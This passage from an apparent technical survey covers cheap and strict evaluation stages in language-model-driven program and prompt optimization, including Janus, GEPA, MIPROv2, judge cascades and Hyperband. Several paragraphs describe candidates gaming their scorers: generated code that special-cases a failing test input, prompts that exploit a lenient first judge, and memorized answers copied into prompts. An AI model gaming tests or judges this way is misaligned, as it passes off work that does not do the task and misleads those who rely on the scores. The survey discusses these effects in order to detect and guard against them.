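When the scorer used during search is a learned surrogate, a strict result can serve as a new training example. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) reviews how often engineers collected such results. A search that relies on the surrogate alone is very likely to settle on a false optimum, a point that scores best on the surrogate but not on the true function. Some users still never evaluated the true function during the search, usually because they assumed that the surrogate was accurate.

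Other researchers re-evaluated a few candidates in every generation, chosen either from the top of the surrogate's ranking or at random. Checking the top candidates finds the errors most likely to mislead the search. Checking random candidates gives a less biased estimate of the surrogate's accuracy and can find good candidates that the surrogate scores too low. A third group re-evaluated a whole generation at regular intervals, or whenever the search had converged under the surrogate's scores.

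Jin criticizes fixed schedules because a surrogate's accuracy can change greatly during a search. If its errors are large, a fixed schedule can make the search oscillate strongly, as the surrogate leads it in one wrong direction until the next true evaluation corrects it, then in another. Adaptive schedules set the number of true evaluations by the surrogate's measured error. In a cycle of ten generations, for example, a user might use true evaluations for one generation when the surrogate predicts well and for five when it does not.

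### Janus

Janus, the system for which Liu and colleagues ran the fluorescent-protein experiment as motivation, goes further than refitting one surrogate. It searches for proxy scorers at the same time as it searches for the programs the user wants. The two searches work together as follows:

1. A language model writes a proxy scorer as a Python program, which may contain equations, thresholds or a coarse simulation of the task.
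2. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in that program to a store of real outcomes. The store keeps the best valid candidates, recent ones, borderline cases of validity and candidates with unusual structures.
3. It ranks the proxy scorers by how well their top choices match the candidates that are really best.
4. It groups the target programs by the similarity of their code and gives each group the proxy scorers with the most credit for that region. These rate each new candidate, which then waits in a pool.
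5. At intervals, it picks a waiting candidate for real evaluation, weighing predicted quality, uncertainty and novelty.
6. It discards the prediction and runs the real evaluation. A candidate can become a parent only if this result is valid.
7. The result changes the credit of the proxy scorers that recommended the candidate. After a batch of results, Janus refits the scorers and rates the waiting candidates again.

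A language model writing the proxy can draw on knowledge that a small set of results doesn't contain. In one test, methods had to predict how many simultaneous senders would cause a computer network to start losing data. Each method had 12 labelled simulations to learn from. On eight new network settings, the language model's formula missed the threshold by half a step on average, compared with more than two steps for the best conventional surrogate.

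The ranking in step 3 uses the formula

F = λ₁(1 − R) + λ₂N + λ₃ρ

where R measures how far the best candidate among the proxy's top choices falls short of the true best, N measures how closely the order of its top choices matches the true order, and ρ measures agreement over the whole store. The first two terms carry most of the weight. A proxy that confuses bad candidates with mediocre ones therefore loses little, while one that overlooks the best candidate loses a lot.

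In step 7, the proxy's credit in a region is

(1 − α)F + αg, with α = n / (n + κ)

where n is the number of real results from candidates that it helped to promote there, g reflects how many of them were valid improvements and how large these were, and κ sets how quickly that record replaces F. With κ = 5, a proxy that starts at 0.8 but has a record of only 0.2 falls to 0.5 after five results and to 0.32 after twenty. It may still have high credit in another region.

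Janus also occasionally sends an unranked candidate straight to the real evaluation. Otherwise, a good candidate that every proxy underrates would never reach that evaluation, and there would be no evidence that the proxies had wrongly rejected it.

Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five design tasks. The baseline had the same starting program and the same budget of real evaluations, but no proxy scorers. They ran each method three times and counted the real evaluations needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement:

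| Task | Janus | Baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 32 | 82 | 61% |
| Managing a network queue | 100 | 222 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 40 | 48 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 3 | 15 | 80% |
| Delivering perishable goods | 5 | 29 | 83% |

The average reduction in evaluations is 59.1%, but this average gives the two shortest searches as much weight as the longest. In total, Janus used 180 evaluations and the baseline used 396, a reduction of 55%. Janus also finished ahead of the baseline on all five tasks.

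Refitting on real results does not guarantee any benefit. A conventional surrogate that Liu and colleagues fitted to numerical summaries of each program's code did worse than the baseline with no proxy on four of the five tasks. They suggest that programs with similar code may behave quite differently. For Janus itself, they removed one component at a time on two tasks and measured the final improvement over the starting program:

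| Version | Network queue | Wavelengths of light |
|---|---|---|
| Full Janus | 6.0% | 656% |
| No evolution of proxy scorers | 5.2% | 430% |
| One proxy scorer instead of several | 5.1% | 341% |
| Ranking by agreement over the whole store | 5.8% | 405% |
| No updates to credit | 4.9% | 383% |

Every removal made the result worse. On the light task, the full version's result varied by about ±120 points, so the order of the four reduced versions means little. The drop from 656% to 405% is still notable because the only change was judging proxies by their overall ranking instead of their top choices.

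Janus needed fewer real evaluations but used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per evaluation as the baseline. At the average number of tokens per evaluation, it would have reached the 99% mark on the battery task with about the same total number of tokens as the baseline. On the light task, it would have used nearly four times as many to save eight simulations, which is worthwhile only if each simulation is expensive. Janus also depends on the quality of the language model. With the weaker of two models on the battery task, it was behind the baseline on average over the run but finished ahead.

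### Adapting to the strict stage

One objection to all these methods is that each returned result lets the search adapt to the strict stage, which then loses independence just as held-out data does when it is reused.

Janus is open to this objection because it returns the candidate with the highest real score it has observed, and those scores come from the simulations that guided the search. On the delivery task, every candidate ran on the same 36 simulated 180-day periods. A policy could score higher by fitting the demand in those periods, and only tests on new periods would show how much of the gain carries over. The baseline had the same advantage, so the objection applies more to the size of the improvements than to the comparison between the two methods.

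The objection has less force against exact counterexamples. Giving the right answer for 0111 is part of the true objective, so adapting to a failure on that input does no harm. But a language model can write a special case for the failing input and leave the fault in place, much as the lookup table stored one answer at a time. A sorting routine might sort 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1 correctly and still fail on other lists with the smallest number last. To prevent this, the user can generate new lists of that kind for every evaluation instead of reusing the one that failed.

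One reply to the objection is to keep a final check outside the search loop. Jha and colleagues reserved test suites with different workload sizes, fresh random numbers and inputs close to numerical limits, and withheld the results from the search. *From Intents to Algorithms* (2026) describes a search for rules that allocate capacity in transport networks. That search returns examples of failures to the language model and selects the final candidate by validation, so the winner's validation result is subject to the optimizer's curse.

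Withholding the last check is not enough if it shares the cheap stage's flaw, as the full RULER benchmark did with CacheCraft's exploits.

Another way to address this is to return rules instead of scores. CacheCraft's length rule, for example, contains no information about the benchmark's texts, so following it does not adapt a candidate to them.

A rule that is too broad excludes good candidates for the rest of the search, and the mistake won't show up in later scores. For this reason, Jha and colleagues check each restriction before enforcing it. CacheCraft's length rule could have rejected the best policy CacheCraft found if the rule had not exempted policies that keep whole blocks of tokens.

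## Prompt search: small samples during search, full evaluation at the end

A solver can prove that a program fails on the input 0111, but no such proof exists for a prompt. The objective is usually a language model's average performance with the prompt on all the questions that users will ask. Nobody can test the prompt on all of them, so the strict stage also produces an estimate, based on a larger or fresh sample, a stronger judge, or human reviewers.

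During search, each prompt is scored on a small sample of questions, and the main error in these scores is often sampling noise. If a prompt gets 70% of questions right, its score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, put the standard error at about 15 points for ten questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. (They are a different team from the one behind Janus.) Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve's users to give the same candidate the same score every time. Using the same questions each time helps with that, but it turns the sampling noise into a consistent bias.

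### Fifty equally good prompts

Suppose a search generates fifty prompts, all exactly 70% accurate, and scores each on 20 questions. If the results are independent, each prompt has a 3.5% chance of getting 18 or more right, but the chance that at least one of the fifty does so is 84%. The highest score averages 18.2 out of 20, so the winner appears to be about 91% accurate. This overestimate is an example of the optimizer's curse in which the prompts' scores differ only by chance.

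The winner scores 70% on average on 500 fresh questions, and between 66% and 74% about 95% of the time.

In practice, a search usually scores all fifty prompts on the same 20 questions, and their results match on most of them. If any two prompts differ on one question in five, the winner's apparent accuracy drops only to the mid-80s.

Suppose that one of the fifty prompts has a true accuracy of 72%. If the results are independent, its advantage on 20 questions is only a fifth of a standard error, so it has about a one in four chance of ranking in the top ten. To be 95% sure of including it, the user would have to keep about 46 of the fifty as finalists.

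The strict stage then needs thousands of questions. This table gives the approximate number per finalist for a 95% chance that the 72% prompt comes first when all the others are 70% accurate:

| Finalists | Different questions for each | Same questions for all | Total answers with the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 4,900 | 2,350 | 11,750 |
| 10 | 6,100 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
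| 50 | 8,700 | 4,100 | 205,000 |

Using the same questions helps because an unusually hard question lowers every prompt's score. The third column again assumes that any two prompts differ on 20% of questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much the difference between an instruction and its rewrite varied from question to question. The variance was roughly 0.03 to 0.2, so 20% is at the pessimistic end. At a variance of 0.03, comparing two finalists would take only about 200 questions.

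Larger gaps in accuracy take far fewer questions to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the gap. If the best of ten finalists leads by 10 points, about 120 questions per finalist are enough. Choosing the worse of two prompts that are 2 points apart lowers accuracy by only 2 points. Most users will therefore get more from an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy than from trying to rank prompts that are nearly equal.

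### GEPA: a gate of three questions

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, improves the prompts in a system that may contain several. It divides the user's examples into a feedback set and a validation set. On three of the six benchmarks in the paper, these held 150 and 300 examples, with about 300 more for the final test. A run goes like this:

1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on the whole validation set.
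2. It picks a parent. For each validation question, it notes which prompts have the best score. It discards prompts that others dominate and draws from the rest, favouring those that lead on more questions.
3. It runs the parent on three feedback questions and records the reasoning, tool outputs and error messages.
4. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the prompts.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three questions.
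6. If the total score is strictly higher than the parent's, GEPA scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the archive. Otherwise it discards it.
7. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the validation set.

The requirement of a strictly higher total comes from the code in GEPA's *how it works*, a documentation page.

A rejected rewrite takes six runs, and an accepted one takes 306 because it is also tested on all 300 validation questions. Although rejected rewrites skip this step, Agrawal and colleagues report that most of the budget still goes to validation. In their runs with Qwen3 8B, GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 evaluations in total, but it needed only 79 to 737 evaluations on feedback questions to reach its best prompts. They suggest using smaller or changing validation sets to reduce the total further.

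A three-question gate is very noisy. Suppose that a rewrite and its parent differ on 30% of questions, each of which is simply right or wrong. A rewrite that is 10 points better passes the gate 40% of the time, an equally good one 28%, and one that is 10 points worse 18%. The gate therefore discards most real improvements and only modestly raises the share of better rewrites among those that pass. It is also biased, because the language model read the parent's failures on the same three questions just before writing the rewrite. Most of the selection therefore has to happen on the validation set.

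The first validation pass can also use up a small budget. Liu and colleagues capped GEPA at 250 calls to the model, and it returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, has no separate validation pass. It estimates the noise from 16 questions, then compares every candidate on the same 10 to 30 questions. BudgetAPO returned the starting prompt in 13% of runs and averaged 63.5% on the test questions, against 59.9% for GEPA. But its selections were noisy too. On fresh questions, the prompt it chose beat the average candidate from the same run by a median of only 1.7 points.

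In the open-source library DSPy, GEPA uses the training set for validation if the user doesn't supply a separate set, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*. The language model that rewrites the prompts then reads some of the questions used to choose the winner, and can copy their answers into a prompt.

### MIPROv2: small batches and periodic full evaluations

MIPROv2 is the current version of MIPRO, an optimizer that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). GEPA writes new prompts throughout the run, whereas MIPRO prepares its instructions and examples before the search. It runs the system on training questions and keeps successful runs as worked examples, and a language model proposes several instructions for each part of the system. MIPRO then searches for the best combination of instructions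 and examples.

In each trial, a statistical model picks a combination that it predicts is promising. MIPRO scores that combination on a small random batch and updates the model. At regular intervals, MIPRO evaluates the combination with the highest average batch score on the full set. At the end, it returns the combination with the best full score. DSPy defaults to 35 questions per batch and a full evaluation every five trials.

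Promotion therefore depends on rank, with no fixed threshold. A combination that the search picks repeatedly is scored on several batches, so its average is more reliable. A combination tried only once can still reach the top by luck, because the standard error on 35 questions is almost 8 points at 70% accuracy. The full evaluation then corrects most of this error.

For a set of 500 questions, five small trials and one full evaluation take 675 runs, compared with 2,500 for five full evaluations. With 100 questions, the numbers are 275 and 500, a much smaller reduction. On two of the tasks in the original experiments, the budget for 50 full evaluations allowed about 300 small trials.

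Both optimizers also use the "full" score to pick the winner, so it is still part of the search, though it is better than the small-sample scores. For strict verification, the user still needs questions that the optimizer has not used.

### How much of the gain survives on fresh questions

Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a small set of questions, which stayed the same throughout the run. They measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on fresh questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA and MIPROv2 with 16 validation questions, which overstated the gains by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

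For one round on fresh questions, their model gives the expected overstatement of the best rewrite as

κe² / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, e is the standard deviation of the part of the measurement error that they don't share, and κ is the average highest value among that many standard normal draws (1.03 for four). Suppose that s is 5 points. If e is 8 points, as it might be with 16 questions, the best of four looks about 7 points better than it is. With 256 questions, e falls to 2 points and the overstatement to less than 1. The formula does not cover later rounds on the same questions, where each comparison inherits the current instruction's luck.

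Several studies of finished optimization runs found a gap too. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to improve the citations in an agent's reports and repeated the search three times. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 edited prompts from several benchmarks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tried to improve prompts that check medical notes. The original MIPRO results allow the same comparison for HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article.

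| Study | Examples used to select | Gain on them | Fresh examples | Gain on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues, first run | 24 | 20.2 | 500 | 7.9 |
| Second run | 24 | 29.0 | 500 | 13.0 |
| Third run | 24 | 14.7 | 500 | 11.2 |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* | Varied | 7.9 | Varied | 5.2 |
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | 20 | 5 to 7 | 47 | None seen |
| Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, HotPotQA | 500 | 13.6 | 2,000 | 10.3 |

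(Gains are in points out of 100. The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, three of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation questions got worse on the test questions, which the average doesn't show. A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts that tied at 16 out of 24 differed by 8.3 points on 120 fresh examples.

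Lumer and colleagues also investigated the cause of their gap. Noise is a better explanation than memorization, although nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorized training questions and answers. The prompt gained only 9.0 points on those exact questions, compared with 20.2 on the validation tasks, which covered different topics, so memorized answers could hardly have helped. Their figures imply a standard error of about 6.5 points for the gain on 24 tasks. With that much noise, the best of six equally good prompts would score about 8 points too high on average. The gap averaged 10.6 points across the three runs.

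Larger selection sets usually leave a smaller gap between a prompt's score during search and its score on new examples. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 medical notes and found similar results on 150 others, though it measured agreement between prompts rather than accuracy.

Testing on fresh questions from the same source can still overestimate how well a prompt works. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a prompt may do well on such questions but worse on harder or related tasks. The GEPA paper contains a likely example. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the final test used types of instruction that were absent from the other two sets. A GEPA variant that also merges prompts scored 28.2% on this test with Qwen3 8B, compared with 36.9% for the starting prompt.

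Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules for accepting rewrites during the search, including one that picks a rewrite on half of the questions and confirms it on the other half. None reliably beat keeping whichever instruction scored higher, possibly because a current instruction that scored high by luck is already hard to beat. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions did remove the average bias in the reported results, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

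*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends measuring the old prompt on the held-out set before the search starts, then releasing a new prompt only if it beats the old one there. In one of its searches, this rule blocked a prompt that had gained 5.2 points on the selection set, with eight wins and three losses.

### Cascades of judges

A language model often has to grade open-ended answers, such as summaries. A *judge cascade* asks a cheaper model first and passes its uncertain verdicts to a stronger one. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence thresholds so that the verdicts agree with human judgments at a chosen rate.

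The judges predict which of two answers people would prefer. A judge's confidence is measured by prompting it several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results. If the confidence is high enough, the judge's verdict stands. Otherwise the comparison goes to the next judge, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict.

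Setting a threshold requires a calibration set of answer pairs that people have already compared, about 500 in the main tests. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it computes an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. For example, if a judge is confident about 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 20 of them, the observed rate is 10% but the 90% upper limit is about 13%, which would meet a target of 15% but not 12%.

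The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set,

Pr(verdict agrees with people | the cascade gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement rate that the user accepts. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Jung and colleagues set the target at 85% agreement. With δ at 10%, the cascade met it in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the evaluations, and two weaker models made the rest. The cascade gave no verdict on 37% of the pairs, which a user would have to send to people or leave undecided.

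Whether the cascade saves money depends on its settings. With five simulated annotators, its fees were 2.8 times those of asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one annotator and a target of 80%, they were 21.5% of that GPT-4 baseline.

### Confident verdicts on selected candidates

The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the pairs the cascade will judge. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and judged answers from others, and the guarantee still held more than 90% of the time. That test was milder than prompt search because nobody had selected the answers for high scores from the judge.

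Even when the guarantee holds, many of the rewrites that a search keeps can be worse than the prompt they replace. Suppose a search compares 1,000 rewrites with the current prompt, and 100 of them are better. (Hu and Tang found that 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements.) The first judge is confident about 90% of the comparisons, and 90% of its confident verdicts are right, whichever prompt is better. It then confidently prefers 81 of the 100 better rewrites and 81 of the 900 worse ones. As guaranteed, 810 of its 900 confident verdicts are right. The search keeps only the rewrites that the judge prefers, however, and half of those are worse than the current prompt.

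The cascade sends only uncertain verdicts to the stronger judge, so those 81 mistakes never reach it. A prompt that exploits the first judge will tend to make that judge confident. If the search then builds on that prompt, later comparisons will contain more answers of a kind missing from the calibration set, and even the overall agreement rate may fall below the target.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a statistical model can fail much as the fluorescent-protein surrogate did, even if it is accurate and calibrated on past data. In its example, none of the predicted benefit of the chosen action is real. Splitting the data into two samples doesn't prevent this, because neither sample contains examples of that action.

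A user can guard against this by sending a sample of the first judge's confident verdicts in favour of new prompts to a stronger judge or to people. In the example, about 10 of 20 such verdicts would be wrong, rather than the 2 expected from a 90% agreement rate. Finalists should go to the strict stage no matter how confident the first judge was.

Lumer and colleagues made a small check of this kind, in which one of them labelled 48 citations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge of factual support agreed with 80% of the 45 labels that could be compared. Seven of its nine errors were too lenient, which a search could exploit. They then re-scored 12 held-out tasks with a judge from another company. The optimized prompt gained 12.9 points under the new judge and 6.9 under the original judges, so there was no sign that the gain came from exploiting the original judges.

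## Dividing a budget between searching and verifying

Checking a finalist, or a judge's confident verdict, uses money or machine time that could have gone to generating more candidates. The saving from a cheap scoring stage depends on its own cost, how many candidates it passes, how many good ones it discards, and what the user spent generating those with a language model. Estimates often leave out the last two.

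### What one good candidate costs

Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the costs of three stages. Let p₁ be the share of candidates that pass the first gate, and p₂ the share of those that pass the second. The expected cost of evaluating one candidate is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

Suppose three stages use 1, 10 and 100 units of budget per candidate, half of the candidates pass the first stage, and a tenth of those pass the second. The average candidate then uses 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 units. Without the middle stage, it would use 1 + 50 = 51. A middle stage saves budget whenever the amount it uses per candidate, c₂, is less than the amount it saves on the next stage, (1 − p₂)c₃, where p₂ is the fraction of candidates that pass the middle stage and c₃ is what the next stage uses per candidate.

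The same arithmetic gives an order for gates that could run either way round. If they reject candidates independently, the gate with the lower c / (1 − p) should go first. A one-second check that rejects 10% of candidates has a ratio of 10, and a five-second check that rejects 80% has a ratio of 6.25. Running the slower check first takes 5.2 seconds on average, against 5.5 for the other order. (A syntax check still has to come first, because nothing else can run without it.)

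These formulas ignore good candidates that the cheap stage discards. With two stages, let g be the cost of generating a candidate, p the share that the cheap stage passes, and β the share of good candidates that it wrongly rejects. Sending every candidate to the strict stage costs g + c₂ each. The cheap stage lowers the cost per good candidate retained if

(g + c₁ + p·c₂) / (1 − β) < g + c₂

The share of candidates that are good would divide both sides, so it cancels out. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 10, p = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the two sides are:

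| Generation cost | With the cheap stage | Strict stage only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 20 |
| 20 | 31.4 | 30 |
| 100 | 145.7 | 110 |

The break-even point is a generation cost of about 16.7. Above that, discarding three in ten of the good candidates already generated loses more than the cheap stage saves on checking. Rearranging the inequality gives the highest false-rejection rate at which the cheap stage still breaks even, (c₂ − c₁ − p·c₂) / (g + c₂). This rate is 73% when generation costs 1, 27% when it costs 20, and 7% when it costs 100. A user with an expensive model should therefore set a more lenient gate than one with a cheap model, even if both use the same scorer.

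All of this assumes that the search can replace a good candidate that the gate wrongly rejects, which is reasonable if the gate makes its mistakes at random. But the sorting routine that spent a moment setting up its workspace would fail the time limit every time, however often the search proposed it.

### CacheCraft's eightfold saving

CacheCraft's cascade cuts evaluation time by a factor of about 3.1, not the "approximately 8×" that Poudel and colleagues report. They explain their figure by the roughly 88% of programs that never reach Stage 2, and 1/0.12 is about 8.3, but this leaves out the time spent on Stage 1. Stage 1 takes about a fifth as long as Stage 2, so the average candidate uses 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32 of the time of a Stage 2 evaluation.

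The table compares the cascade with sending every candidate straight to Stage 2, using the midpoints of the paper's timing ranges (75 seconds for Stage 1 and 375 seconds for Stage 2) and 30 seconds for generation. The last column uses the paper's other pass rate, 30 to 40%.

| Time counted | Saving if 12% reach Stage 2 | Saving if 35% reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 only | 8.3× | 2.9× |
| Both stages | 3.1× | 1.8× |
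| Both stages and generation | 2.7× | 1.7× |

A saving of two or three times is still worth having, but in the run that produced the published eviction rule there may have been none. That run took about 8.5 minutes per proposal. Generation and both stages together take 6.5 to 9.5 minutes, so most proposals probably went through everything. This fits that run's lenient Stage 1 threshold. When nearly every candidate passes, Stage 1 only adds to the time. (The paper's estimate for its short runs as a group, 4 to 6 hours per 100 proposals, would imply that only 10 to 30% reached Stage 2.)

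The 1,500-proposal run took about three weeks, or 20 minutes per proposal, but generation and both stages account for at most eight of those minutes on average. Something other than the listed steps must have used more than half the time. Measuring what a cascade saves therefore requires timing the whole loop with and without it.

### From milliseconds to days

Liu and colleagues' paper on Janus lists how long it takes to validate one result in several fields. The last column below multiplies each time by 1,000 to show how long it would take to check 1,000 candidates one after another.

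| What the check does | Time for one | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices | 0.7 milliseconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Confirms that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 0.62 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Simulates a light-trapping cavity in three dimensions | About 10 hours | 1.1 years |
| Simulates five seconds of traffic among 6,144 networked machines | 11 to 27 hours | 1.3 to 3.1 years |
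| Charges and discharges a real battery 100 times | About 4 days | 11 years |

A cascade is pointless in the first two rows. If a language model needs 30 seconds to write each candidate, as CacheCraft's did, even a first stage that took no time and made no errors could save only 2% of the time on the spheres. A real first stage could also introduce errors. However, the times in these two rows are for checking a finished object. If the candidate is a program that spends an hour looking for that object, a short trial run may be a useful first filter.

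In the last three rows, searching through even a few hundred candidates requires a quicker score, and the savings justify a lot of extra generation. Janus's 59.1% average reduction in real evaluations easily outweighs its additional model calls when an evaluation takes ten hours.

Google Cloud's guideline of ten minutes per evaluation falls between these extremes. At that speed, one machine can evaluate 1,000 candidates in about a week. If the limit applies to the average time per candidate, a one-minute check that passes 10% leaves room for a 90-minute full evaluation, since 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 10. However, the guideline is meant to keep the loop moving, and meeting it on average may not do that. Extra machines shorten the queue, but a promising candidate still can't become a parent until its 90-minute evaluation finishes.

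Researchers also differ on what to count against the budget. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which uses language-model agents that run experiments, reports evaluator calls and model fees as separate budgets, and includes evaluations that fail or time out. *ExpEvolve* (2026) counts only the programs evaluated, not the model calls for proposing, annotating, probing and judging ideas. This is a fair simplification when evaluation takes hours, but when it takes milliseconds, a method that vets many ideas before writing one program will look more efficient than it is.

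### Successive halving and Hyperband

The cascades described so far mostly use fixed thresholds. *Successive halving* instead ranks the candidates after a short test, discards the worst, gives the survivors a longer test, and repeats until one remains. Researchers developed it for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give a schedule that starts with 81 candidates and keeps a third of them each time. With test cases as the resource, it looks like this:

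| Round | Candidates | Test cases for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole schedule takes 405 test runs, while running all 81 tests on all 81 candidates would take 6,561. Without early rejection, 405 runs would be enough to fully test only five candidates. The total falls to 297 if the search reuses survivors' earlier results and runs only the additional tests.

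The first round is the weak point because it eliminates 54 candidates using only one test case. Starting with fewer candidates and testing each for longer would be safer but would explore less of the search space. Li and colleagues call this the "n versus B/n" problem, where B is the budget and n is the number of candidates. They show that early scores are sure to rank two candidates correctly once each score is within half the gap between the two final scores of its own final value. If scores settle slowly, or if the best candidates are nearly equal, the user needs longer tests and therefore fewer candidates.

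The user rarely knows either of these things in advance. Hyperband deals with this by running several schedules:

| Starting candidates | Test cases in the first round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5 |
| 27 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 |

These numbers come from the paper's worked example. Its general formula gives 34, 15 and 8 candidates for the middle three schedules. Not knowing which schedule is best means running all five, which uses up to five times the budget of running the best one alone.

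In a small image-recognition experiment that Li and colleagues repeated 70 times, the second most aggressive schedule performed best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. On a larger image set, CIFAR-10, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search, and repeating only the most aggressive schedule also worked very well. On a third set, of house-number photographs, an older method with its own early-stopping rule beat Hyperband. Aggressive early rejection therefore usually worked well in these experiments, but not always.

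The theory assumes that candidates come from a fixed distribution. An evolutionary search breaks this assumption because the scores in one generation determine the parents of the next. The method fits better within a single batch of children, or at the end of the search, when the user has to narrow a large archive to a few finalists.

### When early and late rankings disagree

Successive halving works as long as the early scores rank the best candidates near the top, even if those scores are all too high or on a different scale from the final ones.

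Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses it to grade formulas that take measurements of an untrained neural network and predict how accurate the network will be after training. The paper also notes that a predictor that ranks networks well in one family can be weak or misleading in another, so a user can't rely on a τ reported for someone else's task.

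Even on the right task, τ can point the wrong way for a gate. Number nine candidates from 1 (best) to 9 by their final quality, and suppose the gate keeps three:

| Early ranking | Kendall's τ | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.83 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 0.17 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The ranking with the higher τ loses the best candidate, while the one with the lower τ makes only harmless mistakes, so measuring how often the best candidates survive the cut is more useful. A user can run a few dozen candidates through both stages and count how many of the final top three or five the early gate would have kept. The sample should include strong candidates from late in a run, because telling a working program from a broken one is much easier than ranking two good ones.

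Noise in the early score does limited damage when the cut is lenient. If true values are normally distributed and the score's error has the same spread, the best of 81 candidates survives a cut to 27 about 95% of the time. If the error's spread is three times as wide, the survival rate drops to 64%, compared with 33% for a random cut. More test cases would reduce this error but would not remove a consistent bias, such as a coarse simulation's tendency to underrate one type of design.

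### Spending the saving on more search

Genetic programming, which evolves programs by random changes and recombination, has the longest record of experiments on running fewer tests per candidate in order to try more candidates. Many of these experiments use *lexicase selection*. To pick a parent, it puts the test cases in random order, keeps only the candidates that did best on the first case, then keeps those among them that did best on the second, and so on. This favours specialists that solve unusual cases, but it may need every candidate's result on every case.

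*Down-sampled* lexicase selection tests programs on a random subset of the cases, redrawn each generation. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) explains that using a tenth of the cases allows ten times as many generations, or a population ten times larger, for the same number of test runs. The paper also reports that earlier work found higher success rates in program synthesis and in fitting formulas to data, and it attributes them to the extra programs the search can explore. Because the subset keeps changing, the population is still tested on most of the cases within a few generations.

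*An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) describes earlier evidence that down-sampling makes it harder to keep specialists, since a generation's sample may contain no case of the kind they solve. With a 10% sample, a given case has a 35% chance of being left out for ten generations in a row. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) points out that a random sample can also be full of near-duplicates, and proposes choosing a more varied subset.

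Down-sampling also helps simpler selection rules. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) tested it on formula-fitting problems with tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and picks the one with the best overall score. Tournament selection improved more than a version of lexicase selection did, and then performed about as well in considerably less time. For those problems, running more search mattered more than the choice of selection rule.

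These results come from a field in which writing a new program costs almost nothing. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes that running the programs usually dominates the bill. With a language model the bill also includes generation, and the saving shrinks accordingly. If a user switches from the full test suite to a tenth of it, the same budget buys this many times more candidates:

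| Cost of the full suite, relative to generating one candidate | Increase in candidates |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2× |
| 10 | 5.5× |
| 1 | 1.8× |
| 0.1 | 1.1× |

More candidates with fewer tests each can also be a bad trade. Take the earlier example in which true values and the error of a single measurement have the same spread. The budget is 10,000 units, one measurement costs one unit, and the search picks the candidate with the highest average. This is the expected true value of its pick:

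| Measurements per candidate | Free generation | Generation costs 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 3.14 | 2.85 |
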